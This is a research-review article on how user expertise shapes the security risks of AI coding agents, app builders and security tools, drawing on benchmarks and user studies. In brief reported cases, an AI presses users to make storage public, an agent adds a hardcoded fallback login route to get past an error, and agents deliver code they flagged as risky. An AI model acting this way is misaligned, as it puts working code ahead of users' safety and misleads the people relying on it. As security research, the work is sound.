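# How the user's expertise changes the risks of AI coding and security tools

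## What AI coding and security tools do, and what counts as expertise

AI coding tools write, change and run computer programs in response to instructions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from large collections of text and code. Since 2022, use of these tools has spread from professional programmers to people who have never written code. AI security tools use the same kind of model to find weaknesses in software, which the user can then repair or use to break in. Both kinds of tool can lead to harm to people who did not use them, such as customers whose records leak from a badly built website. The amount of harm depends partly on the tool and partly on the user's skill, though greater skill does not always reduce it.

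### From suggesting code to running it

The oldest tools in wide use are coding assistants, which suggest code that a person then places in a program. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, began as a kind of autocomplete. A programmer types a comment such as "sort customers by date of last order" and Copilot suggests code to do it. A chatbot that answers a question with code to copy is also a coding assistant.

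A coding agent plans, edits files and runs commands by itself towards a goal the user sets. For example, if a user tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the checkout page crashes when the basket is empty, the agent searches the project for the cause, changes the files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, distinguish coding agents from coding assistants by who executes the work, regardless of the model's quality. This distinction matters for safety because a person using an assistant has to handle each piece of code at least once in order to use it, while a person using an agent can use the code without handling it at all.

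Agents differ in how closely people watch them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) distinguish synchronous agents, which work while the developer watches and approves changes, from asynchronous agents, which work on a task unsupervised and return a finished proposal. They acknowledge that the distinction is becoming less clear, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

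App builders such as Replit and Lovable mainly serve people who are not developers. For example, a yoga teacher types that she wants a page where students can book and pay for classes, and the builder produces the page, its database and a public address. She may never open the code. Building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code largely unread is called vibe coding. Agents for non-programmers now do more than build apps. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had launched Cowork, a file-management agent that is essentially a friendlier version of Claude Code, to make such work easier for people who do not program.

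AI security tools read a program's code, or probe a running program from outside, and report the weaknesses they find. An engineer might give one the code of a payroll site and get back a warning that the password-reset page accepts unlimited guesses, along with a proposed fix. A criminal who ran the same tool on the same code could use that warning to break in. Finding weaknesses is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. Attackers also use AI agents to carry out parts of a break-in.

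### A flaw that leaves the program working

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to read, change or disable something without permission. CodePath's teaching guide *Insecure Direct Object Reference* gives the example of a web page that displays an invoice. The page's address ends in the invoice number, TPX-104. The program fetches the matching invoice from the database and displays it without checking whether the person asking is the customer on the bill. Anyone who changes 104 to 105 may see a stranger's invoice, and a short script that counts upwards could collect all of them. The flaw belongs to "broken access control", the highest-ranked category in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications.

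This page looks fine to the builder and to every honest customer, because each of them logs in, clicks on an invoice and sees the right one. It also passes ordinary testing, which checks that the program works for someone who uses it as intended. The flaw becomes visible only when someone requests an invoice they should not see and the program shows it to them.

AI tools can produce code that works but is insecure. *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) includes code that ChatGPT wrote to let visitors upload files to a website. The uploads work, but the code also lets a visitor place files outside the intended folder, overwrite existing files and upload a malicious program. One more sentence in the request might have prevented some of these problems, but the user would have had to know there was something to ask for.

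### Four kinds of expertise

The word "skilled" can refer to several abilities that matter for the invoice page in different ways. Programming experience, meaning years or depth of practice in writing software, lets a person read the code and follow what it does. Security experience, meaning training or work in protecting software from attack, leads a person to ask who else could open the page. Someone can have a lot of programming experience and little security experience. For example, a programmer may spend fifteen years on graphics for games and never have to decide who is allowed to see a record.

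Domain expertise means knowing the particular task well, whether or not the person can program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives two examples. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never programmed in Python, but who specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong at month-end, is an expert at that task. The accountant's knowledge protects the figures, but it may not protect the salary file that the script leaves in a shared folder.

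It is no longer unusual for engineers to work in a language they don't know. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and dated each one's adoption of Claude Code by the first change that listed the agent as co-author. In that month, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, against an earlier average of 0.9, and the number of languages new to that developer's record rose by 1.2. Quispe and Xu accept that the timing does not prove the agent caused the increase, because a developer may install an agent when a project requires a new language. They also describe the change as one in what people can deliver, which did not require anyone in the study to learn to write a new language unaided.

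Their economic model assumes that an agent's output is worth nothing to a developer who cannot specify and verify it. This seems too optimistic for security, because the invoice page earns money from its first day whether or not anyone has verified it, and the customers bear the harm from any flaw that a check would have caught.

Tool experience, meaning how long or how often a person has used a given AI tool, can also vary independently of the other kinds of expertise. One senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of software engineers working with agents, said that some seniors may lack good habits for steering language models that juniors who started their careers with AI already have. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to treat a job title as a measure of skill with the tool.

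### A formula for expected harm

These kinds of skill act at different points between a request and a loss, and a simple product keeps the points apart:

**H = N × f × (1 − d) × e × L**

H is the expected harm from the software that one person, or one group of people, puts into use.

| Term | Meaning | What the user's skill can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Programs the person deploys | Programming, domain and tool experience all help people finish more software, which raises N |
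| f | Flaws per program as first written | Security experience lowers f when the user asks for the right protections |
| d | Share of flaws that someone catches before release | Programming and security experience raise d |
| e | Chance that an attacker exploits a remaining flaw | Mostly in the attackers' hands, though the user decides whether the program faces the open internet |
| L | Loss when an attacker does so | Domain expertise can lower L, for instance by keeping sensitive data out of the program |

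Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of flaws that reach the public. In an invented example, a novice ships 2 programs with 10 flaws in each and catches 10% of them, which leaves 2 × 10 × 0.9 = 18 flaws. An expert ships 20 programs with 6 flaws in each and catches half, which leaves 20 × 6 × 0.5 = 60. The expert's programs have fewer remaining flaws each, 3 against the novice's 9, but the expert releases more than three times as many flaws in total.

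The expert leaves more flaws in total only because the expert produces more programs (N). With 6 programs, the expert would leave 18 flaws, the same as the novice, and with more than 6 the expert leaves more. But four such novices together leave 72 flaws, which is more than the one expert. An app builder that brings in many beginners can therefore affect the total number of flaws more than any single user's skill does.

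The last two factors can also reverse the comparison. If attackers were four times as likely to exploit the novice's flaws, perhaps because automated scans pick up such obvious ones, the novice's 18 would count as much as 72 of the expert's. If the expert works for a bank and the novice runs a page for a chess club, L would be much higher for the expert. The total is the right measure for someone who wants to know where most leaks will come from. A fair judgement of whether the work was worth its risk would instead use harm per program or per unit of benefit, because the expert in the example has supplied ten times as much software.

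The formula multiplies averages as though its terms were independent, which could mislead because they probably are not. A reviewer who catches half the flaws is likely to catch the easier half. The remaining flaws may also be harder for an attacker to find, so a higher d would come with a lower e. If the remaining flaws are instead the most damaging ones, the product understates the harm.

### Who uses AI to code, and whose output grows

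The gap between 2 programs and 20 was an assumption. Researchers have measured whether AI tools widen the difference in output between novices and experts, and the results have changed as the tools have.

The largest study by number of developers, Daniotti et al. (2026) in *Science*, covers 160,097 people on GitHub, 100,097 of them in the United States and the rest in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. Surveys of AI use rely on what people admit to, so the researchers built a classifier, a program that uses the code itself to predict whether a person or an AI wrote it. To be certain that the human examples were written by people, they mainly used functions (self-contained blocks of a program) from 2018, before capable models existed. To create the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a function from that description. On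 code it had not been trained on, the classifier scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran it on 5 million Python functions from 2019 to 2024.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 24% in France, 23% in Germany and 20% in India. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the research, reports 15% for Russia and 12% for China. In the United States, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, while the most experienced developers used it for 27%.

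Output showed the opposite pattern. Daniotti et al. compared the number of commits (saved bundles of changes to a project) each developer made at different times. A rise in AI use from nothing to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. The figure was 6.2% for senior developers, while early-career developers had no statistically significant gain. Senior developers also tried more libraries (ready-made components) that were new to them. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that experienced people interpret AI code faster and spot its mistakes sooner. If so, the same ability would raise both N and d.

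The study defines experience as years active on GitHub, a rough stand-in for programming experience that does not measure security expertise. It covers only open-source Python code, its data end before coding agents became common, and it did not assess code quality. Classifier errors probably make the gains look smaller than they were.

Newer tools seem to have reversed both of the earlier findings about experience. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, when the company rolled out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code, usually reviewed by a colleague first) than the researchers estimate they would have without the agents. Junior engineers' odds of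 trying Copilot CLI were 13% to 14% lower than those of mid-level engineers. Among people who used the agents, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more output than mid-level engineers.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Junior engineers at Microsoft have passed a hiring process and work among reviewers, so they differ greatly from newcomers on GitHub. An agent that runs its own tests may also provide some of what beginners lacked when they had only suggestions. The Microsoft result is the better guide to current tools inside a company, but it would be rash to apply it to beginners working alone.

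N is the number of programs in use, not the number of commits or pull requests. Releases, the packaged versions that go out to users, are a closer measure. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, Demirer and colleagues estimate that adopting autocomplete and both types of agent raises commits by 180% in all, the number of projects a developer works on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. People still have to review, combine and launch what the agents write, and that work has not sped up to match. With a 30% increase in the invented example, the expert ships 26 programs and leaves 78 flaws instead of 60, unless the remaining flaws per program fall from 3 to about 2.3. Better checking could plausibly cancel an increase of that size, and worse checking could easily double it.

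There is no such estimate for the yoga teacher. Daniotti et al. observed contributors to open-source projects, Murphy-Hill and colleagues observed a company's engineering staff, and Demirer and colleagues left out Replit and Lovable because those tools mainly serve non-developers. The nearest evidence comes from app marketplaces, which Demirer and colleagues also examined. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown, and a larger share of them never attract even a modest number of users. If many of these apps come from beginners, N is rising fastest among programs that have few users and for which L is therefore often small.

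## What the tool builds when nobody asks for security

The yoga teacher asked for a booking page without specifying whether one student can open another's booking, how the site should store passwords, or how many wrong guesses the login page should allow. She left these and many other security decisions to the tool, so its defaults determine how secure the finished site is. In the formula, those defaults determine f, the number of flaws per program as first written, for every user who states no security requirements. Few developers state any, as the next section describes.

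Someone who knows a security requirement can state it with almost no effort. A security engineer would add "students may open only their own bookings" in a few seconds. The teacher would agree with that rule if someone read it to her, but nothing on her screen prompts her to write it.

Even when the tool raises a security choice openly, a user may not recognise it as one. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe extending a video tool that a marketing colleague had vibe-coded at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. The AI recommended making the video tool's file storage public. When they objected, it replied that every company does this, and it offered a private alternative only after they firmly refused. A less confident user could easily have accepted the recommendation at either point and exposed unreleased brand material.

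### Code that works and code that is secure

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) describes the best-known early test of these defaults, from 2021. Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios that invited dangerous kinds of flaw, and found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. The result is dated, since Copilot only completed code at the time. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) cites a similar 2025 figure from Veracode, which found a common web weakness in about 45% of code samples from more than 100 models. Veracode sells tools that look for such weaknesses, so it benefits from a high number.

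Academic benchmarks now test agents on larger jobs. The agent builds a feature from a description, and the researchers then run two hidden sets of tests. One set checks that the feature works, and the other attacks it, for instance by uploading a file designed to overwrite something outside its folder. The main score counts only code that passes both sets, because a program that did nothing would pass every security test.

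*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that human programmers had written insecurely and later repaired. The agent that completed the most tasks, running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the features and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. In one failure, the agent wrote a password check whose response time depended on whether the account existed, so an attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames were real. A user testing the login page would be very unlikely to notice this.

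Those models are from 2025. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six leading models of 2026 on 450 tasks whose descriptions never mention security. Five of the six wrote working code for about 90% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of tasks, the highest share, and the others did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. Some of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team. They tested the team's model and also used it to prepare the tasks, but it ranked in the middle.

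This does not mean that three-quarters of everyday AI code is vulnerable, because each task centres on a place where a real program once had a flaw, and for most of the tasks the researchers favoured the harder cases. Memorisation may also have lowered the scores. When security experts examined failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the flaw. The overall rate depends on the tasks. On a different set of 48, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 wrote secure code in 87.1% of attempts without being asked to.

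The differences between kinds of flaw are more informative. Across the six models, Wu and colleagues found working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory safety, such as checking that a program does not read past the end of a list. Careful programmers include such checks without being asked. The share was 18.3% for access control, the category of the invoice flaw, and 0.7% for tasks where the program had to withhold certain information from its responses. In those tasks, nobody had told the agent which information was private, and it could not find this out from the code it was working on.

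### Adding one sentence

Wu and colleagues then gave four of the models the same tasks with an added sentence, which a complete beginner could write, asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. Three models improved by 15 to 22 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed. Other researchers have tested similar reminders, or have told the agent exactly which weakness to avoid, which normally only an expert could do. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, cites one such result from BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the complete server side of a web application and the code is then tested with attacks.

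| Test | Model | Added instruction | Working and secure before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | General request for security | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | General request for security | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Max | General request for security | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General request for security | 18.0% | 19.1% |
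| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Sonnet 5.5 | General request for security | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | Name of the weakness | 11.8% | 15.1% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | Names of the weaknesses | 56.1% | 68.6% |

In the "before" condition, the SusVibes agent already had a light reminder to consider security, so its row understates the effect a first mention of security might have. In Wu and colleagues' test, the reminder helped most with flaws that have a standard fix. The three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety and on file handling, but stayed near the bottom on withholding information.

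Farinha argues that a model can score low either because it cannot write the protection or because nobody told it that the protection was required. To separate these causes, he gave models a list of security requirements selected to fit each task. On 28 BaxBench applications, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of programs that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18, because the stricter code failed more functional tests. One program, for example, required passwords of at least eight characters, while the benchmark's test tried to register with "pass1". That program was arguably right, but others failed because of real coding errors. Farinha wrote the requirements manual himself and works for a secure-software firm, and 28 applications are too few to be conclusive. The result still suggests that missing instructions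 explain a good part of the low scores.

### Two hundred live applications

Benchmarks don't show how often such flaws reach the public. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for them in applications already online. They searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, and removed projects that were very small, very large or poorly documented. They kept those in which AI had made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, nearly all of them for the web. Of the web applications, 984 were publicly reachable, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

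Two AI agents, each using two sets of auditing instructions, examined the code and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the remaining cases and kept only those both judged exploitable.

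The researchers found 1,186 vulnerabilities in the 200 applications, an average of 5.9 per application, and 182 of the applications (91.0%) had at least one. They rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. Broken access control was the largest category and affected 64% of the applications. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large volume of customer information.

Deng and colleagues attribute the vulnerabilities to three causes:

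- **Forgotten security duties (13.5%).** In one application, the login code contained a note to add password checking later. Nobody did, so the site let people in without checking their passwords.
- **Security put below function (23.1%).** When a login error blocked progress, for example, an agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password, and the route stayed in the program.
- **Requirements never recognised (63.4%).** Most of these were protections that nobody had asked for and the agent did not add, such as cleaning text from outside before displaying it. Some were the user's omissions. One agent exported database backups on the assumption that the user would keep them private, and the user published them on GitHub.

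The validation is unusually careful for a study of this size, but the study has limits. The sample contains only projects whose owners made the code public. The researchers did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so the 91% does not show that vibe coding is worse than hurried work by people. They also did not measure anyone's skill, so a senior engineer who let Claude Code write a weekend project would count the same as the yoga teacher. They inferred the causes from the code, its comments and its history, and usually could not see the user's requests, so a few of the "never recognised" flaws may have begun with a bad instruction.

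### The same programs with and without a security paragraph

In his November 2026 experiment, Andročec tested whether asking for security changes what the tools build, which a survey of finished applications cannot show. He wrote 100 specifications, ranging from a page that greets visitors by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built every one twice, once from the specification alone and once with a security paragraph added, worded the same every time, which made 400 applications. The paragraph asked the agent, among other things, to store passwords in scrambled form, check all user input, let people act only on their own records, and keep secret keys out of the code.

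Andročec then ran the same automated scanners on all 400 applications. Some scanners read the code, while others probed the running application. With the paragraph, the average fell from about 20 findings per application to between 13 and 14. After adjustment for tool, programming language and task complexity, there were 35% fewer findings with the paragraph (rate ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71). The paragraph worked about equally well with both agents. The reduction was around 40% for simpler applications and between 26% and 30% for more complex ones, although Andročec considers the evidence for that difference weak.

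Scanners reported these findings, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. Scanners flag patterns, such as a missing instruction to the visitor's browser, whether or not the pattern is dangerous in that program. They also miss flaws that depend on the program's purpose. A scanner that opens invoice 105 cannot detect that this customer should see only invoice 104. The true reduction in vulnerabilities could therefore be larger or smaller than a third. Andročec's earlier pilot study offers some reassurance, because he reviewed every finding by hand. Across six pairs of programs, he confirmed 51 weaknesses in those built without security instructions and 24 in those built with them, and none of the 24 was critical or high in severity. Only manual testing detected the most severe weakness in the pilot. However, the pilot was very small, and he was the only judge.

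The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of dependencies (packages by other people that a program lists as required), which is a drawback. The average rose from 3.2 to 6.3 per application with Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 with Codex. The agents seem to have treated the security requirements as features to build. Among applications without user accounts in one language ecosystem, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 45% of those built without it.

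More packages brought more warnings about packages with known flaws. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, while high-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. The average package was no riskier than before. All the warnings that came only with newly added packages traced back to three of those packages, which had equivalents without the problem. The 12 applications that used only the equivalents had no high-severity warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this comparison is weaker than the main experiment. Still, it suggests that a security specialist could add instructions to the paragraph about which packages to use, while a novice probably could not.

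### When a programmer's habits make things worse

People who know how to program usually write more detailed requests than beginners. Deng and colleagues tested whether such detail helps. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities from their survey, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature, three times under each of eight conditions. With a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the result should be ready for production lowered the rate to 11.0%. With detailed technical instructions and no mention of the flaw, the rate was 45.7%.

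The researchers conclude from the agents' logs that detailed instructions made the agent follow the specification more literally and add fewer protections of its own. If so, programming experience without security experience could raise f. But the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the experiment does not show how real programmers phrase their requests. The phrase "ready for production" does not guarantee security either, as the login experiment below shows.

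Existing code has a similar effect. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill in a missing piece of real programs, each prepared in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working and secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42% when it was not. Across five models, the average gap was 35 percentage points. Telling the agent to follow the project's existing style, which is normally good practice, widened the gap. A general reminder about security narrowed it but did not close it. A novice who joins a well-kept project therefore benefits from earlier programmers' care, while an expert who takes over a neglected one has to fix its insecure code as well as write good instructions.

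### Telling the tool to check its work

A user who does not know what to ask for can still tell the tool to check its work, but this alone seems to help very little. When Deng and colleagues added a request that the agent review its changes, the old flaw came back in 23.8% of runs instead of 25.7%. Repeated revision can even make code less secure. In a 2025 experiment by Shukla, Joshi and Syed, cited in Andročec's pilot study, five rounds of AI refinement increased critical vulnerabilities by 37.6%.

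In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (July 2026), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues got much better results with a different kind of second request. They studied login systems built by five combinations of coding tool and model. The first prompt described the pages and asked for production-ready code. The second added the word "secure". The third also included a long list of requirements from the password and login guidelines of NIST, the American standards agency. For the fourth, which they call reprompting, they returned to code the tool had already written, supplied the NIST list again, and told the tool to mark each requirement as complete, partial or missing and then finish the job.

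The first prompt usually produced a working login system that still lacked important protections, such as a limit on password guesses. Adding "secure" brought modest and uneven gains, the NIST list brought a clear improvement, and reprompting did best. Singh and colleagues conclude that reprompting is strictly required for a comprehensive result, but their evidence does not fully support this. They built the scoring sheet largely from the same NIST guidelines, so the list told the tools much of what they would be scored on. They also did not test reprompting without the list, so the gain may come as much from the checklist as from the second attempt. Deng and colleagues found that a plain request for a review had only a small effect, which suggests that the checklist matters more.

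The list is public, and the researchers used an AI tool to extract it from the official document. A novice could do the same, but would first have to know that the document exists and that a login page needs it.

### How much of an expert's advantage a paragraph can supply

In the previous section's invented example, the novice's programs began with 10 flaws each and the expert's with 6. If a standard paragraph removed 35% of the novice's flaws, 6.5 would remain, which is close to the expert's starting point. But the novice catches only 10% of flaws before release, so about 5.9 per program would reach the public, compared with 9 without the paragraph and 3 for the expert. The paragraph would therefore close about half of the gap. The true share is unknown, because the 35% refers to scanner findings and the other figures are invented, but the evidence reasonably suggests a large, partial gain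 for new web applications. Existing programs probably benefit less, because much of their security was determined before the request was made.

A paragraph of security instructions is best at replacing the expert's memory for standard protections. These vary little between websites, so one person can write them down for everyone, and a toolmaker could include them in every request. Software may also do some of the work of deciding which protections a task needs. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports one comparison in which guidance matched to each task's risks led to safe Python code in 90.8% of cases, while guidance about randomly chosen weaknesses did so in 40.1%.

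A standard paragraph of instructions can't specify which information in a particular program is private. On the booking site, a student's note about a back injury might be for the teacher alone, while the class timetable is for everyone. The yoga teacher knows this better than a security engineer would, so she could supply the missing rule in one sentence if something prompts her to think of it. The paragraph also provides no way to confirm that the agent followed it. In 90 of the 434 runs in which Deng and colleagues saw an old flaw return, the agent acknowledged the risk in its output but delivered the insecure code anyway. To find out whether the booking site is safe, someone still has to log in as one student and try to open another student's note.

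## Experiments on whether experienced developers write safer code with AI

An experienced developer might check, without being reminded, whether one student can open another's note, or ask for the right protection at the start. Tests of generated code alone cannot show whether people do this, because a user can reject a bad suggestion, repair it or add new flaws. Several research teams have therefore given people programming tasks, some with AI and some without, and searched the finished code for flaws.

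Most of these teams mainly wanted to know whether people with AI write less secure code than people without it. Measuring the effect of expertise also requires comparing experienced and inexperienced people who use the same tool. Testing whether AI makes experience less important is harder still, because it requires experienced and inexperienced people both with and without AI, and enough people in each group to tell a real difference from chance.

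### The early disagreement

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked 47 people, most of them university students, to solve short programming problems within two hours. They randomly gave 33 an assistant running on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while the other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web. The problems included writing functions that encrypt and decrypt a message, and writing a function that opens files only if they are in a particular folder.

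On four of the five problems, the people with AI wrote secure solutions less often than the people without it. On the folder problem, 12% of the people with AI wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without. On a problem about adding records to a database, 36% of the people with AI left the program open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field. Results on the fifth problem, the only one in the language C, were mixed.

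On every problem, people with AI rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than people without AI rated theirs. Within the AI group, people who trusted the tool more tended to write less secure code. On the folder problem, people with insecure solutions rated their trust in the AI to write secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure solutions. Only 1% of requests to the assistant contained any wording about security.

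Perry and colleagues also recorded how long participants had programmed and whether they had taken a security class. Across all five problems, after adjusting for background, access to AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Never having taken a security class was associated with a reduction of about the same size. Both estimates are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (a p-value below 0.05), with p-values of 0.056 for AI and 0.049 for the class. More years of programming were associated with more secure answers, but this result fell just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.059. In the same analysis, no effect on any single problem remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The study is therefore weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, both that AI does harm and that expertise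 helps.

Security training might help by making people less likely to copy the assistant's outputs into their code. On the encryption problem, people without security experience copied 22.4% of the outputs, while people with it copied 9.2%. On the database problem, the figures were 25.3% and 6.7%. The two groups hardly differed on the other three problems.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reported a more reassuring result in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and a random half of the students had an assistant running on a smaller Codex model. C programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, so a small mistake can let an attacker write data where it does not belong. The researchers used a test from medicine that checks whether a new drug's side effects are not much worse than those of the existing treatment. They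 set the limit at 10% more severe flaws per line of code. The assisted group met this limit for functions that compiled, meaning they could be turned into a running program (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed it for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06).

The assisted group finished more work, which a count of flaws per line leaves out. These students produced 204 functions that compiled, compared with 139 in the other group, and those functions contained 451 severe flaws, compared with 290. Flaws per function were nearly equal, at 2.21 and 2.09. In the formula for expected harm, AI left f almost unchanged but raised output, so the total number of flaws grew by more than half. Students in the assisted group wrote 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws.

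Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, studied 25 people, 19 of them graduate students. Each worked on one C problem with GitHub Copilot and a different one without it. The median security score on the easier problem, a sign-in function, was 81.8 out of 100 in both conditions. The median on the harder problem, which involved processing a file of transactions, was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. Asare and colleagues present this as a possible benefit on difficult problems, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who produced working solutions to both problems, 8 did better with Copilot and 9 without it.

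### Why the answers differed

The programming language probably explains part of the disagreement. Both studies that found no clear harm used C, as did the one problem on which Perry and colleagues found none. In his retrospective *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) points out that people make so many mistakes in C, with or without AI, that these shared errors can hide a difference between the two groups. He adds that the result could reverse for the server side of a web application, where SQL injection and login flaws are the main dangers.

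The tasks also required different knowledge. Perry and colleagues asked for encryption and digital signatures directly, so a participant could fail just by accepting a weak method from Codex. The shopping list was an ordinary program whose security depended on details such as checking the length of an item's name. The students who wrote it also had two weeks, which gave them far more time to notice a problem than the two hours Perry's participants had.

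The studies also differed in which answers they counted. Asare and colleagues scored only programs that ran and passed a basic test, while Perry and colleagues reported secure solutions as a share of all answers, including those that did not run. On Perry and colleagues' signature problem, 3% of the people with AI had a secure solution, compared with 21% of those without it. But 36% of the AI group's answers did not run or could not be judged, compared with 14% of the other group's. Some of the gap in security may therefore reflect code that did not work, which nobody would have put into use. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, argue that inconsistent methods produce many of the conflicting findings in this field, and recommend checking that code works before judging its security.

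With samples this small, chance could have produced much of the rest. The early experiments also provide little evidence about expertise. Asare and colleagues deliberately recruited people regardless of security experience and left its effect to future research. Sandoval and colleagues set out to study the assistant rather than its users' expertise.

### A web application with five security checks

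In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on the kind of program that Sandoval had in mind, with developers' experience as one of the main questions. They hired freelance developers through Upwork and analysed the work of 159: 53 without AI, 53 with the free version of Google's Gemini and 53 with the paid version. Each developer built part of a web application in Python, with registration, login and a personal list of websites. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security. The developers averaged 6.5 years of programming experience.

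Two researchers reviewed every submission and gave one point for each of five protections. Of the 159 submissions, 138 worked, and only those count in the results. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The share of working programs with each weakness shows where the differences arose:

| Weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
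| Passwords stored insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting: text from one visitor runs as code in another's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery: another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send an unwanted request | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Input not properly checked | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Gemini seems to have helped with password storage and SQL injection, two of the best-known problems in web security. It made almost no difference to request forgery, which nearly everyone missed. Only four participants reported taking any measure against it. The two groups with AI rated the security of their own work slightly higher, at 5.4 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, than the group without AI, at 5.2. All three groups were fairly confident in their programs, which failed about three of the five checks on average.

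The differences in total score between the three groups were not statistically significant, although the difference between the paid Gemini group and the group without AI came close (p = 0.065). Jost and colleagues excluded 30 people who had finished the task, because they used AI when they should not have, used the wrong tool or used none. They excluded 14 from the free Gemini group but 7 from the group without AI, so the remaining groups may differ in ways that chance does not explain.

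Programming experience did have a significant effect, but the paper reports two sizes for it. According to the text, one standard deviation more experience (about five years in this sample) multiplied the odds of passing a check by 1.43. The table of results gives 1.23, and a later sentence in the text agrees with the table. At the average score of about 2 out of 5, an odds ratio of 1.23 adds roughly a quarter of a check, and 1.43 adds a little under half. Either way the benefit is modest, and a developer with five more years of experience would still be likely to fail at least half of the checks.

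Eleven of the participants with Gemini described using their own knowledge to verify or correct its output, which may be how experience helped. One wrote that Gemini's first version of the login code would have stored passwords as plain text. If experienced people generally catch more of these mistakes, experience raises d, the share of flaws that someone catches before release. But Jost and colleagues saw only the finished code, so they could not check who had caught which flaws.

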